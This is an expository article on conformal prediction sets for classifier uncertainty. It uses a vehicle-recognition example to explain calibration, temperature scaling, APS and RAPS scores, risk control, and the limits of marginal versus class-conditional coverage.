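# Conformal prediction sets as an alternative to single confidence scores for operators

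## The problem with one answer and one score

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing a predictive model's uncertainty. A conformal predictor returns a set of possible answers rather than the single answer an ordinary classifier gives. The sets are designed to include the true answer at a rate users choose beforehand, such as 90% of the time. Engineers can apply the method to an existing model without retraining it, using the model's outputs and labelled examples.

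Some systems identify objects for an operator, who sees the output and must then decide or report something. These systems usually show one label with a confidence score, the single number a model attaches to its top answer. They could show a prediction set instead.

An operator might sort vehicle images using a classifier with six labels: tank, armoured carrier, supply truck, ambulance, bus and tractor. For one image, the classifier gives 0.48 to tank, 0.31 to carrier, 0.16 to truck and 0.05 to the other three labels combined. A conventional display shows only "tank, 48%", while a conformal display might show {tank, carrier, truck}.

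The first display doesn't show how the other 52% was divided among the other labels. Here most of it went to two other vehicles that an army might use. If 0.40 had gone to ambulance instead, the operator would still read "tank, 48%", but the risk of acting on it would be very different. The set shows the alternatives, but the operator can no longer see that tank scored three times as high as truck. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, noting that a set gives no measure of how credible each item in it is. A designer could address this by printing the scores beside the labels, or could skip conformal prediction and list the three highest-ranked labels every time. Unlike such a list, a conformal set comes with a stated rate at which it contains the correct label, so a fair comparison has to begin with what the 48% means.

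### Softmax and calibrated scores

A neural network classifier ends in a layer that produces one raw number for each label, called a logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function converts them into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

softmax value of label i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₆))

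The following logits would produce the values in the vehicle example, if the last three labels share their 0.05 equally.

| Label | Logit | Exponential | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 2.00 | 7.39 | 0.48 |
| Carrier | 1.56 | 4.76 | 0.31 |
| Truck | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0.16 |
| Ambulance | −1.36 | 0.26 | 0.017 |
| Bus | −1.36 | 0.26 | 0.017 |
| Tractor | −1.36 | 0.26 | 0.017 |

The division makes the last column look like a list of probabilities. It does nothing to make 0.48 the real chance that the vehicle is a tank. As *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains, softmax scores satisfy the basic axioms of probability without any guarantee that they match what happens. The function also shares out a total of 1 whatever the image contains, so a photograph of a boat would still receive six vehicle scores. (A prediction set has the same limit, since it can only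 list labels that the classifier has.)

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct predictions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example that out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the score. If an operator gathered all the images with a calibrated score of 48%, the top label would be right on 48 of every 100. Calibration is a property of the whole group, so a single image cannot confirm or refute it. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, compare this to weather forecasting. If a service makes 50 forecasts of rain in a year at between 70% and 80%, its figures are about right if rain falls on 38 of those days, but not if it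 falls on only 20.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose 200 of 1,000 images fall into a bin with an average score of 0.90, and the classifier is right on 150 of them. The share correct is 0.75, the gap is 0.15, and the bin adds 0.03 to the expected calibration error. Because the formula ignores the sign of the gap, an overconfident model, whose scores run too high, can get the same figure as an underconfident one. The figure also depends on the choice of bins and becomes unreliable on small test sets. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*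 (Lane, 2025) identifies 82 major metrics, so a supplier who claims that a system is "calibrated" needs to state which metric and test images were used.

### How far raw scores can mislead

The common warning that neural networks are overconfident goes back largely to Guo and colleagues. They compared LeNet, a 5-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error was 16.53%.

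Guo and colleagues explain this overconfidence by the way networks learn. Training minimises a penalty that grows as the probability on the correct label shrinks. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. The network makes more errors on new images, but its scores remain inflated. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks with less weight decay (which limits the size of a network's internal weights), although Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the errors.

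They also found that a simple fix, temperature scaling, worked well. It divides every logit by one number, T, before the softmax step. Engineers choose T using labelled images that the network did not train on. With T = 2, the tank's score in the vehicle example drops from 0.48 to 0.34, the carrier's drops from 0.31 to 0.27, and the truck's rises from 0.16 to 0.20. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too. On the ResNet above, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. Anyone who proposes prediction sets has to compare them with scores corrected this way, because raw scores are too weak a baseline.

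Those results are from 2017, and newer image classifiers do not all err in the same direction. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of web photographs in 1,000 classes. All three tended to be underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016.

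Overconfidence has not gone away, however. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of models that answer questions about images, InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. It found that every model was overconfident on medical images and that larger versions were no better. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* describes a case closer to the operator's, in which a network judged whether an image contained a vehicle and gave scores too close to 0 and 1. A model's age or size is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be overconfident or underconfident, so someone has to measure this on the kind of imagery the operator will see.

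Even a good repair can stop working when the imagery changes. Hekler and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet pictures with fog, blur and similar damage at five levels of severity. At the two highest levels, EVA's calibration error was larger with temperature scaling than without it, by 0.018 and 0.034. Some uncorrected newer models became better calibrated as the damage increased, because they started out underconfident and the corruption raised their confidence relative to their accuracy. That advantage disappeared on skin images, where the same designs had been trained on a much smaller, specialised collection. The experiment did not include aerial or infrared pictures of vehicles, which are probably closer to the skin images than to web photographs.

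In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues studied calibration under real changes, such as a new scanner or region, across eight tasks and 420 trained models. Classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. However, methods that improved calibration on changed images often worsened it on familiar ones. The review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes both overconfidence and underconfidence in object detectors, which locate and name objects, after a change of imagery. These errors varied by class, object size and region.

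### Sets, coverage and the data behind them

A prediction set is a list of candidate answers that the system shows instead of a single answer. It can hold one label, several or none. A clear side view of a tank might give {tank}, while the harder image above gives three labels, so the length of the list indicates uncertainty.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Over 1,000 images, sets with 90% coverage contain the true label about 900 times and miss it about 100 times. The share of misses that users accept in advance is the error rate, alpha (α), and the target coverage is one minus alpha:

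P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here X is a new image, Y its true label and C(X) the set that the system shows. If the vehicle in the example turns out to be a supply truck, the set {tank, carrier, truck} counts as correct because it includes the true label, while the single answer "tank, 48%" is wrong. This standard is lenient, since a system that always listed all six labels would reach 100% coverage without helping the operator. Bellotti and Zhao therefore judge conformal predictors by the size of their sets, preferring smaller ones, and point out that a higher confidence level tends to make the sets larger. In their medical example, the set {B, D} narrows four diseases to two, and the doctor can order tests to distinguish between them.

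The promised coverage comes from calibration data, which are labelled cases that engineers keep out of training and use to set the threshold for the prediction sets. An operator might mistakenly take the sum of the softmax values for tank, carrier and truck, which is 0.95, for the chance that the set is right. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses about 500 calibration images. The procedure checks how well the model's scores fitted the true label on each image and sets a cutoff that would include the true label at the chosen rate. The images must be new to the model, because its scores on training images would look better than its scores in use.

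Because of this step, the guarantee does not require a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates treat softmax values as a rough indication of uncertainty that the calibration data then correct. If the scores were pure noise, the sets would still reach 90% coverage, but each would be a random selection of labels, large enough to include the true one 90% of the time. A weak model therefore gives the operator longer lists. Temperature scaling, which repairs the scores, also needs held-out images, so that requirement is not a disadvantage of sets. The conformal guarantee holds for any model and any number of calibration images, whereas temperature scaling adjusts the scores as well as one number can and guarantees no particular accuracy.

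The guarantee requires exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a sequence as exchangeable when it is equally likely to appear in any order. For the operator, this means that shuffling the 500 calibration images together with the new one would not change their joint probabilities. The condition is weaker than the usual assumption that every case is an independent draw from the same source. Images drawn at random without replacement from a fixed archive, for example, are exchangeable even though each draw changes what is left for the next. But if engineers collected the calibration images in summer and the operator now looks at vehicles under snow, the new image is not exchangeable with the calibration images, and the proof of coverage does not apply to it.

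The approach began with *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998), which attached a measure of confidence to the single predictions of a support vector machine, an earlier kind of classifier, and tried the method on handwritten digits. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory of prediction sets in the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005, second edition 2022). Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" while they were writing it.

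Operators need evidence on two questions that the mathematics doesn't settle. The first is whether the promised coverage holds in use, when the places, seasons and sensors may differ from those behind the calibration data. The second is whether people decide better when they see {tank, carrier, truck} than when they see "tank, 48%". Hullman and colleagues consider the value of sets for human decisions unsettled, because a coverage rate has no clear connection with what a decision maker is trying to achieve. Even when a set contains the true label, the operator can pick the wrong one from it.

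## How a conformal set is built

Most conformal systems use split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002. Engineers set aside some of their labelled images as calibration data, and the classifier stays fixed from then on.

The engineers then choose a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly a candidate label fits an image according to the model. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) gives the standard choice for classification as one minus the softmax value:

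s(x, y) = 1 − softmax value of label y on image x

If the classifier gives a picture 0.93 for tank, the label "tank" has a score of 0.07 on that picture. If it gives only 0.20, the score is 0.80. The engineers compute this score for the true label of each of the n calibration images and sort the results from smallest to largest. The threshold, written q̂, is the score in position k:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

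The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. When a new image arrives, nobody knows its true label, so the system computes the score of every label and shows all those at or below the threshold:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}

### The threshold in the vehicle example

Suppose the engineers have 19 calibration images, far fewer than a real system needs, and the sorted scores are:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.30, 0.37, 0.45, 0.54, 0.63, 0.74, 0.85, 0.94

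With an error rate of 0.10, k is ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.85. A label therefore enters the set if its softmax value is at least 0.15. The set for the ambiguous image contains tank (0.48), carrier (0.31) and truck (0.16), and leaves out the other three labels, at 0.017 each. The set for a clear image, with 0.93 for tank and the other 0.07 spread evenly over five labels, contains only tank. The table shows the sets for the same two images at other error rates.

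| Error rate | Position k | Threshold | Lowest softmax value admitted | Ambiguous image | Clear image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.37 | {tank} | {tank} |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.15 | {tank, carrier, truck} | {tank} |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.94 | 0.06 | {tank, carrier, truck} | {tank} |
| 0.01 | 20 | none | 0 | all six labels | all six labels |

If the ambiguous vehicle is a supply truck, the set built at the 20% setting omits the correct label. At 1%, the threshold would be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist, so the system has to list every label for every image. With a 1% error rate, the system needs at least 99 calibration images before it can exclude any label.

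### Why the guarantee holds

Angelopoulos and Bates give the full proof, which only involves counting positions. The new image's true label has a score, but nobody knows yet which score it is. The set contains the true label exactly when that score is at or below the threshold.

Add the hidden score to the 19 calibration scores, which makes 20. If the images are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the hidden score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on up to the largest. Each position has a probability of 1/20. The hidden score is at or below the 18th calibration score whenever it takes one of the first 18 positions, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. For any n and any α of at least 1/(n + 1), the same argument gives:

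P(Y is in C(X)) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the top of the fraction, so there is an upper bound as well:

P(Y is in C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 500 calibration images and a 90% target, coverage lies between 90% and 90.2%. Tied scores can push coverage above 90.2%, but not below 90%. The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new image. Without it, engineers with 20 calibration images would take the 18th score, and their coverage would be 18/21, or about 86%.

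This probability averages over the choice of calibration images as well as over new ones. Once the engineers have fixed a batch of calibration images, the system's long-run coverage may be a little above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the 19 images above, the average coverage is 90%, but there is about an 8% chance that it is below 80%. With 1,000 images, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using roughly that many.

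Images kept for calibration cannot be used for training, which matters when labelled examples are scarce. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, describe an alternative that uses all the data for both. It divides the data into several parts, trains one classifier with each part held out, and scores each image with the classifier that was not trained on it. This requires several rounds of training, and the proven coverage drops to roughly 1 − 2α, although the coverage observed in their experiments was usually 1 − α or above.

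### What a poor model costs

A weak model produces longer lists because its threshold is higher. It often gives the true label a low softmax value, which raises the calibration scores and therefore the threshold. If the 18th score in the example were 0.985 instead of 0.85, every label with a softmax value of at least 0.015 would enter the set, and the ambiguous image would get all six labels. If a classifier gave every label 1/6 on every image, all its calibration scores would be 0.83, and every set would contain all six labels.

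Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, measured this effect with nine networks on ImageNet. They drew 20,000 images for calibration and another 20,000 for testing, and repeated the draw 100 times. With one minus softmax as the score and a 90% target, ResNet-152, whose top answer was right 78% of the time, produced sets averaging 1.76 labels. ShuffleNet, whose top answer was right 69% of the time, produced sets averaging 4.14. Both reached 90% coverage, so an operator could not tell them apart by that figure, and anyone buying a system should ask for the average set size too.

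### Three ways to score a label

Any score function gives the same coverage guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, because a bad score produces needlessly large sets. One minus softmax is a strong candidate for the default because, as *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) notes, it gives the smallest sets possible when the softmax values are correct.

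It can also give empty sets. At the 20% error rate above, a label needs a softmax value of at least 0.37, so an image with values of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04 would get no labels. At the 10% rate, the example cannot produce an empty set, because the highest of six values is always at least 0.167. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, points out that empty sets become common only when the error rate is higher than it needs to be. If a classifier is right 95% of the time and its users accept 10% misses, the sets have to leave out some correct top answers to bring coverage down to 90%. An operator might wrongly take an empty set to mean "none of these six vehicles". A designer can avoid the problem by always showing at least the top label, which can only raise coverage.

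Romano and colleagues object that one minus softmax applies the same cutoff to easy and hard images, and so tends to fail on the hard ones. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), starts from an imaginary classifier whose probabilities are exactly right. For a 90% target, it would list labels from the most probable downwards until their probabilities added up to 90%. Real softmax values are not accurate enough for this. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tried it with the network ResNeXt-101, the lists contained the true label 88.9% of the time. APS therefore finds the cutoff from calibration data. Its score for a label is the sum of the softmax values from the top label down to and including that one:

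APS score = softmax values of all higher-ranked labels + softmax value of the label itself

Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, add a penalty for labels far down the ranking:

RAPS score = APS score + λ × (rank of the label − k_reg), with the penalty set to 0 if the bracket is negative

Here λ is the size of the penalty and k_reg is the number of labels exempt from it. The table shows both scores for the two vehicle images, with λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 1.

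| Label | Ambiguous image: softmax | APS | RAPS | Clear image: softmax | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Carrier | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.014 | 0.944 | 1.044 |
| Truck | 0.16 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.014 | 0.958 | 1.158 |
| Ambulance | 0.017 | 0.967 | 1.267 | 0.014 | 0.972 | 1.272 |
| Bus | 0.017 | 0.983 | 1.383 | 0.014 | 0.986 | 1.386 |
| Tractor | 0.017 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

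Each method needs its own threshold because the scores are on different scales. Suppose calibration gives APS a threshold of 0.96. Both the ambiguous image and the clear one then get three labels, even though carrier and truck have only 1.4% each in the clear image. Such small values barely change the running total, so a threshold close to 1 admits many of them. The effect is much worse with 1,000 labels, because the order of hundreds of near-zero labels is mostly chance. If a few per cent of the true labels are in that tail, APS has to include many tail labels to achieve its coverage. The RAPS penalty spreads out the scores in the tail. With a RAPS threshold of 1.00, the clear image would get only tank, and the ambiguous one would get tank and carrier.

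APS can also produce empty sets, and does so on the easiest images. With a threshold of 0.90, the ambiguous image would get {tank, carrier}, while the clear one would get an empty set because 0.93 already exceeds the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by including the label that takes the total past the threshold. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that APS reduces the problem of empty sets but produces much larger sets than one minus softmax.

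The original APS score also has a random element. It multiplies the label's own softmax value by a random number between 0 and 1 so that coverage exactly matches the target. Romano and colleagues give an example with three labels, whose true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a target of 50%. Showing the top label alone would be right 60% of the time, so to bring that down to 50% the procedure shows an empty set one time in six. The randomness makes little sense for an operator, who could open the same image twice and see two different sets. Boman shows that the guarantee does not need the random number once calibration has set the threshold. In Boman's tests, every version of APS gave smaller sets without it.

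(The printed algorithms for both APS and RAPS tell the reader to take the k-th largest calibration score, although the proof for RAPS correctly uses the k-th smallest. In the 19-image example, an engineer following the printed wording would set the threshold at 0.02 instead of 0.85.)

### How much the choice of score matters

In the 2020 ImageNet tests with ResNet-152 at 90% coverage, APS sets averaged 10.4 labels, RAPS sets 2.1 and one-minus-softmax sets 1.8. A top-k display, which always has the same length, needed about 2.6 labels for the same coverage. Among images where the network ranked the true label fourth to sixth, however, one-minus-softmax sets contained it only 23% of the time, against 68% for APS. Such failures are possible because the 90% coverage is an average over all images.

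APS does not always produce large sets. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 90% coverage and found an average of 1.60 labels per set for APS and 1.77 for RAPS. In the 2020 tests, the averages for a network of the same design were 12.3 for APS and 2.6 for RAPS. The difference between the two methods evidently depends on the trained network and the details of the procedure, so engineers have to measure it on their own system.

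Boman compared the scores at error rates from 0.1% up to the classifier's own error rate. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average set size was 15.5 labels for APS and 9.9 for RAPS. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, APS gave the smaller sets, averaging 1.19 labels against 1.35 for RAPS. A six-label vehicle classifier is closer to the CIFAR-10 case, since it has few low-ranked labels for RAPS to penalise. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), which used seven categories, one minus softmax gave smaller sets than either APS or RAPS, so this simplest score is a reasonable place to start for a short list of vehicle types.

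Some newer scores do better than all three. One of Boman's candidates measures how far the classifier's output for an image is from the average output for calibration images of the same class. It gave the smallest sets for every network and dataset tested except the two ResNets on ImageNet. But Boman used only one setting of the RAPS penalty, so a tuned version of RAPS might have done better.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues trace part of the problem to the softmax function. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax values unchanged, so they don't reflect whether the logits were high or low overall. In one of their examples, a network gave its top label a softmax value of 1.0 on an easy image and 0.998 on a hard one, where the true label ranked only 27th, even though the logits were very different. Their method multiplies the usual score by a factor computed from the logits, which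 shrinks the sets for familiar images and enlarges them for unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet, this cut the average APS set from 39 labels to 33 at 99% coverage but changed almost nothing at 90%.

Those last figures also show how steeply the number of labels can rise with coverage. With the ordinary APS score, the same network needed 1.6 labels at 90% coverage, 4.0 at 95% and 39 at 99%. An operator can check four candidates, but 39 would be of little use unless they had something in common, such as all being types of truck.

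### Limiting something other than misses

Coverage counts each set as either right or wrong. This suits an image with one true label, but an aerial image might show a tank, a truck and an ambulance. A set that includes the tank and the truck but not the ambulance is partly right, and its users may care about the share of objects missed. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to such cases.

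They start with a loss, a number that says how bad a set is for a given image. Here it could be the share of true labels missing from the set, which is one third for the list above. A setting λ (unrelated to the RAPS penalty) controls how generous the sets are. With λ = 0.7, for example, the system shows every label that the model scores at 0.3 or higher. Raising λ adds labels, and the loss must never increase when it does. The procedure then chooses the smallest λ that satisfies:

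(n / (n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration images, and B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when the loss is a share. The second term acts as if the new image had the worst possible loss. With 19 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the condition is met when the losses on the 19 images add up to no more than 1. That could be one image with everything missed or three images with a third missed on each. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, one miss is allowed. The lowest threshold that leaves only one calibration score above it is then the 18th smallest score, the same threshold that ordinary conformal prediction uses, so ordinary conformal prediction is a special case.

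The proof resembles the earlier one. Suppose the engineers knew the new image's loss at every setting and chose the smallest λ that kept the average loss over all n + 1 images at or below α. By exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would be at most α. In practice, the engineers don't know the new image's loss, so they assume the largest possible loss and choose a λ at least as large as that one. A larger λ cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

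Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on photographs of everyday scenes with 80 possible classes, using 4,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on missed classes. The average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.96%. They also applied the method to medical images, with the same limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model failed to mark, and the resulting share was 9.87%.

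The requirement that the loss never rises as sets grow excludes some quantities that operators care about, such as the share of false alarms in a list, which can rise or fall as the list gets longer. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the procedure can fail badly for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach by showing that the guarantee depends on the stability of the procedure. Using a loss that never rises as sets grow is one way to ensure that stability.

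### The price in a medical example

When the underlying model is weak, limiting missed findings can mean flagging many findings that aren't there. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfGuide, a system that flags possible findings on chest X-rays for a doctor to accept or reject. It uses an existing image model to score 14 categories, such as pneumonia, fracture and "no finding", and conformal risk control to select which ones to keep. A second model then writes short arguments for and against each selected category.

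Banerjee and colleagues calibrated the system on 202 X-rays. When they limited missed findings to 10% to 15%, the strictest range they report, the system kept an average of 11.6 of the 14 labels. The test X-rays averaged only 2.8 true labels, so a doctor would have had to reject most of the list. The researchers chose a limit of 45%, which left 7.3 labels, because stricter limits produced too many false alarms and because results hardly changed between 45% and 55%. That stability suggested that the setting did not merely reflect chance features of the calibration images.

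On 500 test X-rays, the sets missed 43% of the true labels on average, which is within the 45% limit. However, the formal guarantee applies to a limit fixed in advance, and Banerjee and colleagues chose theirs after looking at the calibration results. The doctor in their design also cannot restore a finding that the system has removed. A 45% limit is hard to defend as a safety measure in medicine, and a better image model would probably help the doctor more than any choice of limit.

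Two AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, simulated the doctors in the main experiment. With the written arguments, GPT-4o-mini removed many false alarms, and the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, rose from 36 for the conformal sets alone to 51. It also removed true findings. The conformal sets had kept eight of the nine cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and both simulated doctors rejected all eight. The only human evidence comes from a pilot with two clinicians, who made 15 decisions each.

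## What a guarantee on average leaves out

"90% coverage" describes the procedure that builds the sets, though an operator who sees it next to the set {tank, carrier, truck} may read it as a 90% chance that the vehicle is one of those three. If engineers repeatedly drew calibration images and one new image from the same source, and built a set each time, at least 90% of those sets would contain the true label. This is called marginal coverage, an average over all cases that guarantees nothing about any one case. For example, a system with 90% coverage can produce an empty set, which is certain to miss the true label, or a set of all six labels, which is certain to contain it as long as the vehicle is one of the six.

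Hullman and colleagues compare the mistake to a common misreading of confidence intervals, the ranges statisticians compute from a sample to estimate a fixed quantity. A 95% procedure gives ranges that contain the quantity in 95% of repeated samples, but even researchers often take 95% as the probability that the one range in front of them contains it. Some applied papers make the same mistake with conformal prediction when they call its sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

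The coverage guarantee doesn't apply separately to short sets either. Suppose two systems sort vehicles into military and civilian, both with 90% coverage. The first gives the correct single label on 80% of images, both labels on 10% and a wrong single label on 10%. The second gives both labels on 90% of images and a wrong single label on the other 10%. A single label from the first system is right eight times out of nine, while one from the second is always wrong. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, use these proportions to criticise studies that keep only single-label sets to raise accuracy. In their own test on skin images, single-label sets did contain the true label more often than the target required. They attribute this to the network's own confidence, which engineers could have used directly.

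### How a rare class gets lost in the average

Suppose 5% of the vehicles an operator sees are ambulances, and the sets contain the true label for 57% of the ambulances and 97% of everything else. Total coverage is then:

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.9215 + 0.0285 = 0.95

Out of 10,000 images, the sets miss 215 of the 500 ambulances and 285 of the 9,500 other vehicles. The system meets a 95% target, yet ambulances account for 43% of its misses.

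Prediction sets are prone to missing rare classes because the threshold comes mostly from common ones. A classifier that saw few ambulances in training may give a real ambulance a low softmax value, and therefore a high nonconformity score. If ambulances make up only 5% of the calibration images, their scores barely move the threshold.

Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern in HAM10K, a collection of images of seven skin conditions. They calibrated on 500 images and met the overall target. The sets contained the true label more often than promised for nevi (ordinary moles), the most common class, and less often than promised for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma. A doctor would want the sets to be more reliable for melanoma than for ordinary moles.

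The shortfall can be much larger. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) benchmarked conformal prediction for high-stakes decisions on 15 datasets with one common and one rare class, such as legitimate and fraudulent card payments. In the worst cases, the prediction sets contained the true label for less than 1% of the rare class. The datasets were tables of records rather than images, and only 0.17% of the card payments were fraudulent.

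### Why no method can promise 90% for every image

Conditional coverage is coverage that holds within a given group, class or single input. In its strongest form, it would apply to each image separately:

P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every image x and every distribution of the data

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adapted a result by Lei and Wasserman to prove that prediction sets can guarantee coverage for each individual image only if they are nearly useless. Unless that exact image has a positive probability of turning up again, its set must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. With six labels and a 90% target, the sets would contain at least 5.4 labels on average.

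A method that promises 90% coverage for each individual picture, in every possible world, has to include every label at least 90% of the time, even for a clear picture of a tank. Suppose it leaves "ambulance" out of the set for that picture more than 10% of the time, over repeated draws of the calibration data. Now imagine a second world that differs from the first only in a tiny group of pictures very similar to this one, all of which really show ambulances. If the group is small enough, the calibration data will almost never include a picture from it, so the method produces practically the same sets in both worlds. But in the second world "ambulance" is the true label for that picture, and the method breaks its promise by missing it more than 10% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every other label.

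The second world is absurd, but a guarantee that assumes nothing about the distribution has to hold there too. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short new proof that a method with such a guarantee can't produce smaller sets on average than one that ignores the image and lists every label with probability 1 − α and none otherwise. Assumptions about the distribution can make conditional coverage possible, as in ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors, but nobody has an equally simple and reliable formula for how vehicles look in photographs.

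In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) examined a weaker guarantee: coverage of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall error rate to α × δ. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 5%, the system would need 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell within one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. They prove, for predictions of numbers rather than labels, that no method can do substantially better. For classifiers with many labels, this approach would produce large sets, since the ImageNet network described earlier already needed 39 labels per set at 99% coverage.

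### Separate thresholds for classes and groups

Engineers can obtain a guarantee for groups that they name in advance. Mondrian conformal prediction splits the calibration data into separate groups and computes a threshold for each. (The name refers to the painter Piet Mondrian, whose pictures divide the canvas into rectangles.) When the groups are classes, the system compares the score for "ambulance" with a threshold that comes only from calibration images of ambulances, and does the same for the other labels. This guarantees coverage within each class:

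P(Y is in C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α, for every label y

Vovk tried this on 4,601 messages labelled as spam or ordinary email. With a single threshold and a target error rate of 5%, the sets missed 3.6% of ordinary email and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight runs. With a separate threshold for each class, they missed 5.1% and 5.2%. In tests by Singh and colleagues, separate thresholds raised coverage of the rare class by 61.7 percentage points on average.

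Raising a label's threshold makes some sets longer. In the vehicle example, suppose ambulances get a threshold of 0.985 while the other five labels keep 0.85. A set now includes "ambulance" whenever its softmax value is at least 0.015. The value is 0.014 for the clear image, so its set is still {tank}. It is 0.017 for the ambiguous image, so that set grows to {tank, carrier, truck, ambulance}. An operator who only has to tell military from civilian vehicles learns little from the longer set. Mehrtens and colleagues found the same problem when they sorted the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant. As they raised the coverage target, a growing share of sets contained conditions of both kinds, and a doctor can't decide how to treat a patient from such a set.

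The class guarantee is also conditional on the true label, which the operator doesn't know. It means at least 90% of ambulances get a set containing "ambulance". If a set leaves that label out, the chance that the vehicle is an ambulance still depends on how common ambulances are.

Groups can also depend on things the operator does know, such as the season or the sensor. Mondrian groups must not overlap, though, and an infrared image taken in winter belongs to both "infrared" and "winter". Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method that allows overlap. They start from the fact that coverage is exactly 1 − α for every image only if

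average of f(X) × (covered − (1 − α)) = 0

for every function f, where "covered" is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. Because nobody can achieve this for every function, they require it only for functions that the engineers choose. If f is always 1, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 for winter images and 0 for the rest, it is coverage within winter.

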